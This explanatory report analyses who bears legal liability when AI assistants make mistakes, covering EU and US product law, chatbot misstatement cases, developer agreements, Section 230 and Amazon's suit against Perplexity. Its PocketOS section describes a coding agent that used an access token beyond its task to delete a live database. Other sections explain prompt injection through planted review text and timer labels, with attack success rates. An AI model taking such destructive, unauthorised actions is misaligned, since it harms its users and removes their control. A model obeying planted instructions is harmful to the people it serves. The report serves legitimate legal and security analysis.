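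Article 15 forbids contract terms that limit or exclude this liability, so the caps and user-responsibility clauses in makers' terms have no effect on an injured user's claim under the directive.

The directive covers only death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm; damage to property; and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. A user who proves one of these can also claim the financial losses that follow from it, such as lost wages after a hospital stay. Pure economic loss and breaches of privacy do not create liability on their own, so the directive would not cover the overspending in version A, the wrong price in version B or the neighbour's exposed details in version E. It would not cover the money lost in version C either, although it treats a security weakness as a possible defect.

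Under the directive, a family can claim the cost of recovering their photographs if an assistant deletes them and there is no backup, but they cannot claim anything if the assistant spends their rent on a mistaken order.

### Which countries have adopted it

A directive takes effect through national laws, which all 27 member states were supposed to have in place by December 9, 2026. The law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by late summer. Another twelve had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

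Germany has since joined the first group. According to Nicolas's *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026), on the German technology site ifun.de, the Bundestag passed the law in October and it applies from December 9. Sweden will be late. According to the Swedish parliament's notice *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (Sveriges riksdag, 2026), the committee in charge backed the bill on November 19, with a proposed start date of January 1, 2027.

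Until a state has turned the directive into national law, an injured user there generally cannot rely on it against a private company. Courts must read existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and a state that misses the deadline may owe compensation. But a shopper in Madrid would still have a harder case in late December than one in Munich.

National laws may not be stricter or more lenient than the directive, except where it allows them to be. Finland, for example, has long rejected the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, and is keeping that rule. Reed Smith also notes that the wording of the draft laws in Finland and Sweden may make the presumption for complex cases easier to obtain. Courts may have to decide whether the directive allows that.

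### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for losses that product liability leaves out. It would have covered claims based on fault, in which the claimant says that someone was careless. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems. In some cases they would have presumed that a defendant's proven fault had caused the AI system's harmful output.

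The proposal could have helped with some purely financial losses and breaches of privacy, because it applied to any damage national law recognised. It would not have created a new right to compensation, so a shopper would still have needed a national rule requiring the assistant's maker to compensate them for overspending caused by carelessness. Such rules are narrow in Germany, for example.

In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Supporters of the withdrawal thought the new product rules were enough and companies already faced plenty of AI regulation. Axel Voss, the German conservative in charge of the proposal in the European Parliament, opposed the decision. In October 2026 lawmakers were still split over whether to bring such rules back (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist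 allies clash over AI liability rules*). A Green member argued that nobody calls a dangerous product innovative, giving the example of a phone charger that explodes in the house.

### Three kinds of defect in American law

American product liability is mostly state law. Many courts follow the American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Torts on products liability (1998), which recognises three kinds of defect.

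A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a crack in a bottle. This category fits software poorly because every copy is the same. A claimant could argue that a bizarre output departs from what the maker intended, but makers know that models sometimes produce such outputs.

A product has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and omitting that alternative made the product not reasonably safe. In version D, the alternative could be checking each product's allergens against the record on the phone. Some states, including California, also let claimants argue that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect.

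A warning defect exists if reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced the risk. The maker could have told users plainly that the assistant ignores allergy records when it shops.

The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz expects claims about AI agents to rely on poor design and missing safeguards and warnings, according to PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026). Florida's attorney general has already used this approach in a lawsuit against OpenAI.

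### Is software a product in the United States?

The Restatement defines products mainly as tangible goods, but it lets courts include other things that are distributed and used similarly. Courts have been most reluctant to do so when the harm came from information. In Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons (1991), two mushroom hunters needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. The federal appeals court held that the book's contents were not a product, but added that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might be one. In 2020 another federal appeals court held that a program that helped judges decide whom to release before trial was not a product under New Jersey law.

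The court reached the opposite conclusion in Garcia v. Character Technologies. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide following months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, refused to dismiss most of the case. She treated the app as a product to the extent that the claims concerned defects in the app, such as missing age checks, but not where they concerned the ideas or expressions in the chats. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech.

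The ruling only allowed the case to go on. In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google, the other main defendant, agreed to settle with Garcia and families in other states on undisclosed terms. The case never went to trial. No appeals court reviewed the ruling, so other judges are free to disagree with it.

Judge Conway's distinction should help the shopper in version D. The design of a companion chatbot is hard to separate from the words it produces, but an order for muesli is not an idea or an expression. The court would still have to accept that an assistant is a product even though much of it runs on the maker's servers, and some judges may call it a service.

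In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami divided the blame for a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot between the company and the driver, who had been reaching for a dropped phone. It found Tesla one-third responsible and awarded about $243 million against the company, mostly in punitive damages. A car is clearly a product, so the verdict doesn't settle whether the law treats software as one, but it suggests that a jury may blame a maker for relying on a distracted user to catch its product's mistakes.

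### The economic loss rule

Even if an assistant is a product, the user in version A usually cannot recover the extra $134 through product liability. In East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval (1986), the US Supreme Court held that ship operators could not use product liability law to claim for turbines that had damaged only themselves. It was a maritime case, but most states follow a similar rule. If a product causes no injury and does not damage other property, the buyer has to rely on the contract and any warranty.

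The rule applies to larger sums too. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes how Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. Nobody was injured and nothing was broken, so the rule would probably defeat a product liability claim for the money.

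Courts argue that buyers and sellers can negotiate over financial risk, and that a buyer who wants more protection can pay for it. They also argue that without the rule, a manufacturer could face claims from everyone who lost money when its product failed. The first argument is weak for consumer assistants, since nobody negotiates with Apple or OpenAI over a spending error. The second is better, but it applies mainly to claims by people who aren't the maker's customers. In version A, the claimant is the maker's own customer and the loss is $134.

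### Bills in Congress and the states

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products under federal law. People could sue developers over defective design or inadequate warnings, and developers could not use their terms of service to take that right away. As introduced, the bill included financial injury in its definition of harm, so it might have covered version A. Congress has not passed it. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would instead shield some developers from lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their systems, if the developers publish certain information about the systems.

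Law360's *Product Liability's Regulatory & Legislative Recap So Far* notes that lawmakers proposed more AI safeguards over the summer and early fall of 2026. No state appears to have enacted a general law that makes AI assistants products, and existing state laws deal with narrower problems. California's AB 316 bars defendants from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, and its SB 243 lets people sue companion chatbot companies that break the law's safety rules.

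### When every part works as designed

In a slight variation on version D, the shop has run out of the user's usual muesli, and its app offers a similar, correctly labelled one that contains hazelnuts. By design, the app sends the assistant the substitute's name, price and product code but not its allergens, which are listed on the product page for human shoppers. The model, which the assistant maker licensed from another company, compares the substitute with past orders and rates it a close match. The maker's own software is also designed to keep health records out of shopping tasks, and it does not ask the user to approve the substitute.

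None of the companies can rule out liability just by showing that its part worked as intended. That would defeat a manufacturing defect claim, but a design can be defective even when the product matches it exactly. For a design defect claim, the user has to identify a product whose design should have prevented the accident.

The model provider has a strong defence. Under the EU directive, it is liable only if the model was defective, and it avoids liability if it proves that the defect came from the assistant's design or the assistant maker's instructions. American law is similar. Under section 5 of the Restatement, a component maker is liable if its component is defective, or if it took a substantial part in fitting the component into a product and that integration made the product defective. Supplying a component to the buyer's specifications is not enough. A valve maker cannot inspect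 every machine that contains its valves. Similarly, the provider of a general-purpose model, which people also use to write poems and computer code, had no way of knowing that this user's phone held an allergy record.

The comparison with valves has limits because a model provider often runs the model on its own servers, changes it after the sale, and promotes it for the tasks that went wrong. Some providers also work more closely with the assistant maker. Google worked with Apple on the models behind the new Siri, which makes it easier to argue that Google took a substantial part in integrating them into the product. Judge Conway allowed a claim of this type against Google to proceed in Garcia, where the mother alleged that Google had contributed to Character.AI's technology.

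The assistant maker is the integrator, the company that combines the parts into one product, and is usually responsible for the whole. In Vandermark v. Ford Motor Co. (1964), California's Supreme Court held that the manufacturer of a finished car could not escape liability by tracing a defect to another company's part. The same reasoning fits the muesli case. The maker chose the model and decided what information it would see and when it would ask the user. The maker's privacy argument is not very strong, because the phone could have compared the allergens with the health record without sending that record to anyone. If the app didn't list allergens, the assistant could have asked the user before accepting any substitute.

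The maker can best reply that it integrated the model but not the shop's app. Ford, by contrast, chose its suppliers and could test their parts. Apple lets apps connect with Siri, but under the directive, merely making that connection possible does not make Apple responsible for a defective app. Google chose the apps for screen control, which looks more like approval. In the closest example in the directive's recitals, a television maker is liable for another company's defective video app because it presented the television as including that app.

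That reply would work if the app had been defective, for instance because a bug made it send the wrong product code. It is less persuasive when the app worked properly, because European courts must consider the foreseeable effects of products used with the assistant when judging it. Shops routinely run out of items and offer substitutes, and an assistant maker should expect some apps to omit allergen information. American law is more favorable to makers. In O'Neil v. Crane Co. (2012), California's Supreme Court held that a manufacturer is generally not liable for harm from another company's product unless its own product contributed substantially to the harm or it participated substantially in creating a harmful combination. The maker of an assistant that placed the order would have trouble avoiding the first exception.

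Critics can fairly say that this approach makes the assistant maker responsible for thousands of apps it has never tested. Some makers might respond by working only with large, approved shops. A small company that licenses its model might not survive one serious injury claim. The directive allows a manufacturer to agree not to recover damages from a small software supplier, but it does not similarly protect a small assistant maker that depends on a large model provider. The assistant maker should therefore be liable for failing to take reasonable precautions, such as asking about substitutes, but not for every error in someone else's app.

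Yao would use the interaction log to find where the assistant departed from the task the user had authorised. In the muesli case, that was probably when the assistant accepted the substitution without consulting the user. This supports a claim against the maker, because the maker decided when the assistant should ask. The log is less useful for deciding whether the app should have supplied the allergen information, because it records what happened, not what a better design would have done.

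| What went wrong | Under the EU directive | Under American law |
|---|---|---|
| Every part worked as designed, and nothing checked for allergens | The assistant is probably defective. The model provider can blame the assistant's design. | The user needs to show a reasonable alternative design, such as a check on the phone. The model provider is liable only if it took a substantial part in the integration. |
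| The model received the allergy record and ignored it | The model may be defective, and so may an assistant that relied on it without another check. The user can claim everything from either company if both are liable. | Both companies may be liable, if the court accepts the assistant and the model as products. |
| A bug in the shop's app sent the wrong product code | The app is probably defective. The assistant maker answers for it only if it approved the connection, or if its own design was unsafe. | The user's main claim is against the company behind the app, if the court accepts the app as a product. |

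Contracts between these companies can settle who reimburses whom, but, as Frankfurt Kurnit points out, they do not bind consumers. In the EU, a user who proves that both the assistant and the model were defective can collect the full amount from the richer company and leave the two to divide the loss. Many American states, at least in some cases, make each defendant pay only its own share, so the user may have to bear the assistant maker's share if that company has gone bankrupt.

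## When does the app or the shop answer?

An app or shop is generally responsible for the prices and descriptions its own software gives out, even when an assistant receives them instead of a person. It has much less responsibility for text that strangers leave on its site, especially in the United States. The shop would therefore generally be responsible in version B of the grocery order, where its app gives a price of $74 but the shop charges $214. It would be much less responsible in version C, where an instruction planted in a customer's review sends the groceries elsewhere.

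### An airline and its chatbot

The best-known decision on a business's own automated system is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims online in British Columbia. On the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt looked for a flight on Air Canada's website. The site's chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt booked at full price and applied within a week. The airline admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but refused the refund and offered a C$200 coupon instead.

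Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything there. He then applied the ordinary test for negligent misrepresentation, which is a careless false statement that someone reasonably relies on and suffers a loss as a result. He found that the airline owed its customer, Moffatt, a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. He also found that Moffatt had no reason to think one part of the site was more reliable than another. Rivers awarded C$650.88, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

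The decision does not bind any court. Business Law Today noted that it isn't a court decision, and the legal academic Steve Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, described it as low-level and superficially analysed, though probably the first of many. Air Canada also defended itself badly, relying on contract terms it didn't produce and giving no information about how the chatbot worked. A company with a clear disclaimer and a lawyer might do better.

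The principle is much older than chatbots. Barry Sookman's blog post *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) treats the decision as a small step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. In State Farm v. Bockhorst (1972), for example, a US federal appeals court held an insurer to a lapsed car policy that its computer had reinstated by mistake.

Few similar disputes have reached a judgment since, partly because the sums are small and companies tend to pay. In April 2025 a support bot at Cursor, which makes an AI coding assistant, invented a rule limiting customers to one device. The company apologised and refunded a customer who had complained. There are also limits to what a customer can rely on. In 2023 a man got a California car dealer's chatbot to agree to sell him a large Chevrolet for $1. He did not get the car, and no reasonable buyer would have expected to get it at that price.

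The Hangzhou Internet Court in China reached the opposite result in a different setting. In a decision reported in January 2026, it rejected a claim by a man whose AI chatbot had given him wrong information about a university and had promised him 100,000 yuan if it was mistaken. The court held that the promise was not the company's own. That chatbot was a general-purpose assistant answering a question about another organization, whereas Air Canada's chatbot was describing the airline's own fares. A grocer whose app reports a grocery price is in the airline's position.

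### The wrong price

Version B looks like Moffatt's case. The shop's app gave a false price, the assistant relied on it, and the user paid $140 more than expected. American law treats the assistant as the user's tool, so a statement made to the assistant should count as a statement made to the user.

The shop has a better defence than Air Canada had, though. Rivers saw no reason why customers should check one web page against another, but a final checkout total of $214 is the price of the purchase the customer is about to make. A person who ignored it would look careless, and software can easily compare two numbers.

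Damages are also a problem. Under the rule Rivers applied, the claimant normally recovers the difference between the price paid and the market value, so a shopper who paid $214 for groceries worth $214 would recover nothing. Moffatt avoided this problem because Rivers treated the bereavement fare of about C$380 each way as the market value. The shopper would do better to argue in contract that the agreed price was $74, especially in the United States, where courts are wary of negligence claims for pure economic loss.

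Consumer law may give the shopper another remedy. California forbids shops from charging more for a commodity than the advertised, posted or quoted price, and a price sent to an assistant as data looks like a quoted price. In the EU, consumers do not have to pay extra charges, such as delivery, that the trader failed to disclose before the sale. They can also claim compensation or a price reduction if a misleading statement about the price led them to buy. The usual test is whether the statement would mislead an average consumer, which fits poorly when only software has read it.

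Under the Uniform Commercial Code, the model law on sales that nearly every state has adopted, a description that forms part of the bargain is a warranty. If the data an app gives to assistants lists a box of twelve cans and the box holds six, the shop has broken that warranty, even if the product page for human shoppers was correct.

### What declaring an action involves

A shop that declares an action for assistants has to describe it, and a poor description can cause mistakes. In the sample code in Google's guide to AppFunctions, the comment above a function becomes the description that assistants use when choosing it. If a grocer describes a function as "get last order" when it actually places that order again, an assistant might call it to answer a question about last week's shopping. The assistant would have followed the description, so the grocer would struggle to blame the assistant's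 maker.

NowSecure, a company that sells security testing for mobile apps, points out that an app's developers still choose which actions to expose but no longer control when an assistant selects them. Siri might call the grocer's order function halfway through a request that also involves an email and a calendar. The grocer's developers therefore need to decide which actions require confirmation and which require the user to sign in or unlock the phone.

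Apple's templates settle part of this automatically, but for a custom action the developer has to set the sign-in rule. NowSecure warns that a mistake there could expose sensitive functions. Developers can also configure confirmations in certain situations, according to an answer on Apple's developer forum, *Guardrails for Siri + App Intents*.

Apple's engineers demonstrated a stricter approach for developers who build an assistant into their own app. Their sample app, a social network for tea drinkers, can order tea. They added a check that runs before every action the model proposes and stops the order unless the user confirms it. The check is ordinary code, so the model cannot skip it, even if someone manipulates the model.

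If Gemini bought groceries on an Android phone without asking the user, the shop could fairly say it had relied on Google's promise of mandatory confirmation, which InfoQ (2026) reported. That argument is weaker on an iPhone, because Apple's system requires confirmation only when it rates the risk as high. A grocer that lets the assistant use its payment function without adding its own confirmation step is relying on Apple's rating, and a court deciding whether the grocer was careless would probably ask why.

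Developers also have to plan for a task that stops halfway, such as when the shop has charged the card but the delivery booking fails. In the exchange on the Apple Developer Forums about audit trails, the same developer asked how Siri handles this and got no answer there. Even without an answer, the shop owes the customer either the groceries or a refund because it has taken the money.

### Who pays under the developer agreements

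Apple published a new version of its developer agreement on June 8, 2026, according to AppleMagazine (2026). The agreement contains a few rules specifically for declared actions. An app may adopt a template only if it can perform the request, and its developer may not supply false or misleading actions or information. The app may use what it learns through these requests only to serve the user or improve its responses, not for advertising.

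The clauses about money are broader and heavily favour Apple:

- Developers are solely responsible for all losses and liabilities connected with their apps and Apple's software.
- They must indemnify Apple against claims about their apps, including claims by users over financial scams or other fraud.
- Apple gives no guarantee that its software works, and caps its total liability to a developer at $50, except where the law requires more for personal injury.
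- Apple warns that the software is not suitable where errors could cause financial damage, which describes a grocery checkout operated by Siri rather well.

Google (2024) has comparable terms for developers who distribute apps through Google Play. Developers are solely responsible for their apps, must give accurate information, and must indemnify Google if an app breaks the law or violates someone's rights. Unlike Apple's indemnity clause, Google's does not apply to the extent that Google's own negligence, misconduct or breach caused the loss. Google's agreement also has no clause about AI assistants, and it took effect two years before Google opened the AppFunctions trial with Gemini.

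These agreements don't bind the shopper, who can still sue either company, but they affect which company ends up paying. Suppose the user in version A sues Apple because Siri ignored the $80 limit, and Apple asks the grocer to pay. The grocer would answer that the claim concerns Siri, not the grocery app. Apple could reply that the indemnity also covers the developer's use of Apple's software, which includes the tools for declaring actions. The grocer probably has the better argument, because California courts generally expect clear wording before they make one company pay for another's negligence. In version B, where the grocer's app sent the wrong price, Apple would have a much stronger claim to reimbursement.

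In *Are there specific developer integration terms or agreements for Siri*, a question on Apple's forum, a developer explained that their company's lawyers wanted the specific terms for connecting an app to Siri. They had found only the short passage on declared actions, whereas Apple Maps has its own terms.

### The deletion at PocketOS

The clearest example so far of several companies contributing to one mistake comes from business software. PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. An AI coding assistant deleted its live database on April 24, 2026, the date given in the AI Incident Database's *Railway API*.

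The fullest account comes from the company's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. He had every reason to be angry, and he wrote it about 30 hours after the deletion, before he knew whether the data could be saved. The assistant was Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, and a cloud company called Railway hosted the data. The events ran as follows:

1. The assistant was working on a routine task in a test copy of the system when it found that some login details did not match.
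2. It searched other files and found an access token, a kind of password for software. Crane's company had created the token to manage web addresses.
3. The token worked for every operation on Railway, including deletion. Crane says that Railway had given no warning of this.
4. The assistant used the token to delete a storage volume, apparently to clear the login problem. The volume held live data.
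5. Railway's system carried out the command without asking for confirmation. The deletion took nine seconds.
6. Railway kept the volume's backups in the same volume, so they disappeared too. The newest backup elsewhere was three months old.

Afterwards, Crane asked the assistant why it had done this, and it listed the safety rules it had broken. He calls the answer a confession. It is weak evidence of the cause, because a model explaining an earlier action generates new text and may not have access to what produced the action. The token's permissions and the record of the command are more reliable evidence.

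| Party | What it could have done | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, the user | Kept the token where the assistant could not read it, and kept a recent backup with another company | Lost access to three months of data for days and rebuilt bookings by hand |
| Cursor, the tool maker | Blocked destructive commands until a person approved them, including commands sent to outside services | Faced public criticism |
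| Anthropic, the model provider | Trained the model to stop and ask when a task runs into an unexpected obstacle | Faced some public criticism |
| Railway, the host | Limited each token to its purpose, delayed deletions, and stored backups separately | Recovered the data and changed its system |

Railway already had the safeguard that would have helped most, a delay before deletions became permanent. In a passage quoted by Tom's Hardware, the company explained that anyone who deleted a volume through its website had 48 hours to undo it, while a deletion sent by software took effect at once. It has since applied the delay to both. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, on Railway's blog, Mahmoud Abdelwahab called people's readiness to hand control to AI agents "the new reality". A host that expects software to send commands has good reason to protect against software's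 mistakes at least as well as it protects against human ones.

PocketOS and its customers bore the loss. On the Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails. By April 30 the data was back, according to Crane and the host (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, ABC News). Crane had contacted lawyers, but there is no public sign that Cursor, Anthropic or Railway paid compensation.

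A lawsuit against Railway would have been difficult. Railway could argue that it received a valid command from a valid token and that its documentation explained what happens to backups. Railway's system had not given PocketOS false information, as Air Canada's chatbot had given Moffatt. PocketOS is a business, so it lacks most of the protections that consumers have against one-sided terms. The EU's new product liability rules would not have helped either, because they exclude data used for professional purposes.

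### Why planted instructions work

In version C the shop's app works properly and the assistant's maker has done nothing unusual, but somebody has written a command into a product review. The assistant may follow the command because the maker's rules, the user's request and the shop's reviews all reach the model as one sequence of text. Developers can label the parts and train the model to give some labels more weight, but the model learns this as a tendency, so an attacker can sometimes overcome it.

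Databases once had a similar problem, because attackers could type commands into web forms. Programmers largely solved it by sending commands and data separately, so that the database never treats data as a command. Language models have no equivalent separation. In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the comparison with databases is dangerous for that reason, and that nobody may ever fully solve the problem in language models.

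Apple's engineers recommend spotlighting, which marks outside text with special tags so that the model treats it as untrusted. They describe this method as only probabilistic, because an attacker can write text that gets around the tags. They prefer safeguards that work the same way every time, such as asking the user to confirm or removing private details before they reach the model. They also cite the programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted text and a way to send information out. A grocery assistant has all three if it can access the user's address, read reviews and place orders.

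Planted text can also take effect later. In one of Apple's examples, an attacker gets an assistant to set a harmless-looking timer whose label contains a further instruction. When the user later asks to see their timers, the assistant reads the label and the attack continues. By then it may be very hard to trace the text to its source.

### How often they succeed

How often an attack succeeds depends heavily on what the assistant is doing. In February 2026 Anthropic published test results for Claude Opus 4.6, the model involved in the PocketOS deletion. In a restricted coding task, the model resisted every attempt by an attacker that kept adapting its text. When the model operated a computer through the screen, with extended reasoning and no extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. With 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded in 78.6% of cases, and Anthropic's additional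 safeguards only reduced that to 57.1%.

Newer models have since replaced Opus 4.6 and are probably harder to fool, so these figures don't establish the rate for assistants on sale in December 2026. The gap between the two tasks is still useful in a dispute because the same model was far safer in one setting than in the other, and the assistant maker chooses the setting.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks designed for each one. Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time, although their original tests had mostly reported attack success rates near zero. An assistant's maker could cite this result to argue that it could not have prevented the attack. A user could reply that a company that knows this should not let its assistant change a delivery address without asking.

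### Claims after an attack

The user in version C has paid for groceries that went to a stranger, and has several possible targets.

The attacker is liable for fraud, but someone has to find them. A redirected delivery leaves an address, though the house may be empty or belong to someone who knows nothing about the fraud. The main American computer crime statute also allows civil lawsuits, but usually only if losses reach $5,000.

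The assistant maker is easier to find, but its terms probably limit the user's claim, as does the economic loss rule in the United States. The user can argue that the maker knew about the risk and still let an assistant that could place orders read strangers' reviews.

The user could argue that the shop should have removed the hidden text or asked for confirmation of the new address. An unfamiliar address on a regular customer's order is a common warning sign of fraud, and a shop can check for it without knowing anything about AI. The claim about the address concerns how the shop handles orders, so it does not depend on who wrote the review.

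The attacker may also have left the user in a dispute with the shop. The order came from the user's account through the user's assistant, so the shop can say that it delivered what the customer ordered. If the bank refunds the user as a victim of fraud, the shop will often lose both the money and the food, and may try to recover its loss from the assistant's maker. A shop that declared its actions under Apple's agreement has accepted a $50 cap on Apple's liability and promised to indemnify Apple against users' claims of fraud involving the shop's app. If the assistant used screen control, the shop may have no contract with the assistant's maker.

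### Does the law protect the site that carried the text?

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996) bars courts from treating a website as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. Since Zeran v. America Online (1997), courts have generally applied this rule even if the site knew about the harmful post and left it up. If the user in version C sues the shop for failing to delete the review, Section 230 will almost certainly defeat the claim.

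The protection does not cover the shop's own content, so it doesn't help in version B, where the shop supplied the wrong price. It also doesn't cover everything a shop does with customers' posts. Many shops now use AI to summarise reviews, and if a summary repeated the planted command, the user could argue that the shop had helped create the harmful text. In Lemmon v. Snap (2021), a federal appeals court allowed parents to sue over the design of an app feature because the claim did not depend on anything a user had posted. The user here could try a similar argument about a declared action that gives reviews to assistants without marking them as written by strangers, but the shop would answer that the harm still came from the review.

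Courts disagree about how far Section 230 protects a site that chooses what to show. In 2024 a federal appeals court in Philadelphia held that TikTok's recommendations were its own speech, so Section 230 did not protect them. Another appeals court rejected a similar argument against Facebook in 2025. Courts could also disagree about whether Section 230 protects a shop that selects which reviews to send an assistant.

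The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 protects hosts too, but less completely. Under Article 6, a host is not liable for illegal content that a user stores with it if the host does not know about the content and, for damages claims, is not aware of facts that make the illegality apparent. Once the host learns of the content, it must quickly remove it or block access. A sufficiently precise notice can give the host that knowledge. Hosts have no general duty to monitor what users post, so a grocer that had never heard of the planted review would normally be protected. If the grocer had ignored another customer's report of the review a week earlier, it would probably lose that protection.

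Losing the protection doesn't make the grocer liable. The user would still need a claim under national law, such as negligence. Under the act, a marketplace also loses the host protection against consumer law claims if it leads an average consumer to believe that it is the seller when another trader is. An assistant that reports only "ordered from the usual app" could make this confusion more common.

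### Could the assistant maker use the same protection?

The assistant maker might argue that it, too, only passed on someone else's words. The wording of Section 230 gives this argument some support, because it covers providers of software that picks, chooses, analyses or digests content, and an assistant that reads reviews and reports them to the user does something similar.

Version C is a difficult case for the maker, though. The user is complaining that the assistant placed an order with the wrong address, which is an action by the maker's own software, rather than that it repeated a review. Section 230 also does not protect a company that is even partly responsible for creating the content at issue, and the assistant generated the order itself. During the Supreme Court argument in Gonzalez v. Google (2023), Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated content might go beyond the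 picking and choosing that the statute protects, though his remark was not a ruling. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the law, have also said that they did not intend it to cover generative AI.

No appeals court appears to have decided whether Section 230 applies to an assistant that acts inside other companies' apps. In Garcia, the Florida chatbot case, Character Technologies asked the judge to dismiss the lawsuit on free speech grounds instead of relying on Section 230. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed in 2023 to remove Section 230's protection for claims involving generative AI, but Congress did not pass their bill.

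The Digital Services Act is an even poorer fit. It protects companies that transmit, temporarily copy or store information for their users. A maker might qualify as a host for conversations that users save on its servers, but the loss in version C came from an order the assistant composed and sent. Under the older version of the rules, the EU's Court of Justice held in L'Oréal v. eBay (2011) that a marketplace loses the protection if it plays an active role that gives it knowledge of or control over the data. An assistant that fills in a delivery address seems to play a much more active role than a site that hosts a review.

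## May an app refuse the assistant, and does refusing change who answers?

A shop that fears planted reviews and misread orders could keep assistants out. Amazon has tried to, and its lawsuit against Perplexity led to the first federal appeals court decision on an assistant that enters a site against the owner's wishes. The court held that the user enters the site and the assistant is a tool. Chinese apps have been more successful at keeping an assistant out, while the EU makes Apple and Google open their phone software to rivals. None of these rules directly settles who pays for a mistaken order, but refusing an assistant gives a shop a good defense against some claims and weakens the position of the maker of an assistant that entered anyway.

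### Amazon's lawsuit

Amazon told Perplexity before the Comet browser's release that it would not allow the company's AI products in its store, according to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026). Comet's assistant shopped there anyway. Much of the dispute concerned the user-agent string, a line of text that a browser sends to each website to identify itself. Perplexity chose not to show in this string when the assistant was active. If it had, Amazon could have blocked the assistant and still admitted people who used Comet to shop by hand.

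Amazon also tried technical blocks, but they didn't work for long. In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, its lawyer Kaba (2025) then accused Perplexity of refusing to operate transparently and told it to keep its agents out of Amazon's sites. Amazon sued a few days later, in November 2025, and in its complaint called the conduct a trespass that "involves code rather than a lockpick" (quoted in Insurance Journal, 2025). Perplexity accused Amazon of bullying and of using legal threats to block innovation.

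Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law of 1986. It is a criminal statute, but victims can also sue under it. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), Amazon had to show that Perplexity:

- intentionally accessed a computer
- did so without authorisation, or went beyond the authorisation it had
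- obtained information as a result
- obtained it from a "protected computer", which covers practically any computer connected to the internet
- caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year

Amazon added a claim under California's equivalent law, which defines access more broadly.

On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues. eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access* reports that she found "strong evidence" that Comet had entered customers' password-protected accounts with their permission but without Amazon's. Amazon had spent well over $5,000 on staff time to detect and block the assistant. The judge ordered Perplexity to keep its agent out of the store and destroy the data it had collected. Perplexity appealed, and Ballard Spahr notes that the courts put the order on hold before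 it took effect.

### Whose visit was it?

Perplexity compared itself to the maker of an ordinary browser, arguing that when someone opens Amazon's site in Safari, nobody thinks Apple has accessed Amazon. MediaPost's *Perplexity Battles Amazon Over Shopping Agent Ban* also reports Perplexity's fallback argument that even if its agent did access the site, the account holders had authorised it to. Amazon replied that Perplexity's servers directed every step the assistant took inside the customer's account.

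Two outside groups, the ACLU and the Knight First Amendment Institute, filed a brief supporting Perplexity. *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) argues that liability in this case would discourage journalism and research, which also rely on automated tools. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, supported Perplexity by joining EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026). Trade groups for retailers, news publishers and airlines also filed briefs.

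Stockopedia reports that at the June hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested the user could be seen as giving Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then uses to enter Amazon's computers. He added that much of the case depended on finding the right analogy. Judge John Hinderaker said nobody wrote the 1986 law with AI in mind, and asked whether an AI agent ever has intent.

On August 4, 2026, the Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction in case No. 26-1444, in an opinion by Judge Milan Smith. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains that the judges first looked at the route the assistant's messages take. Perplexity's servers receive screenshots and send back instructions, but only the browser on the user's computer contacts Amazon. Amazon's expert had conceded this, according to PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back*.

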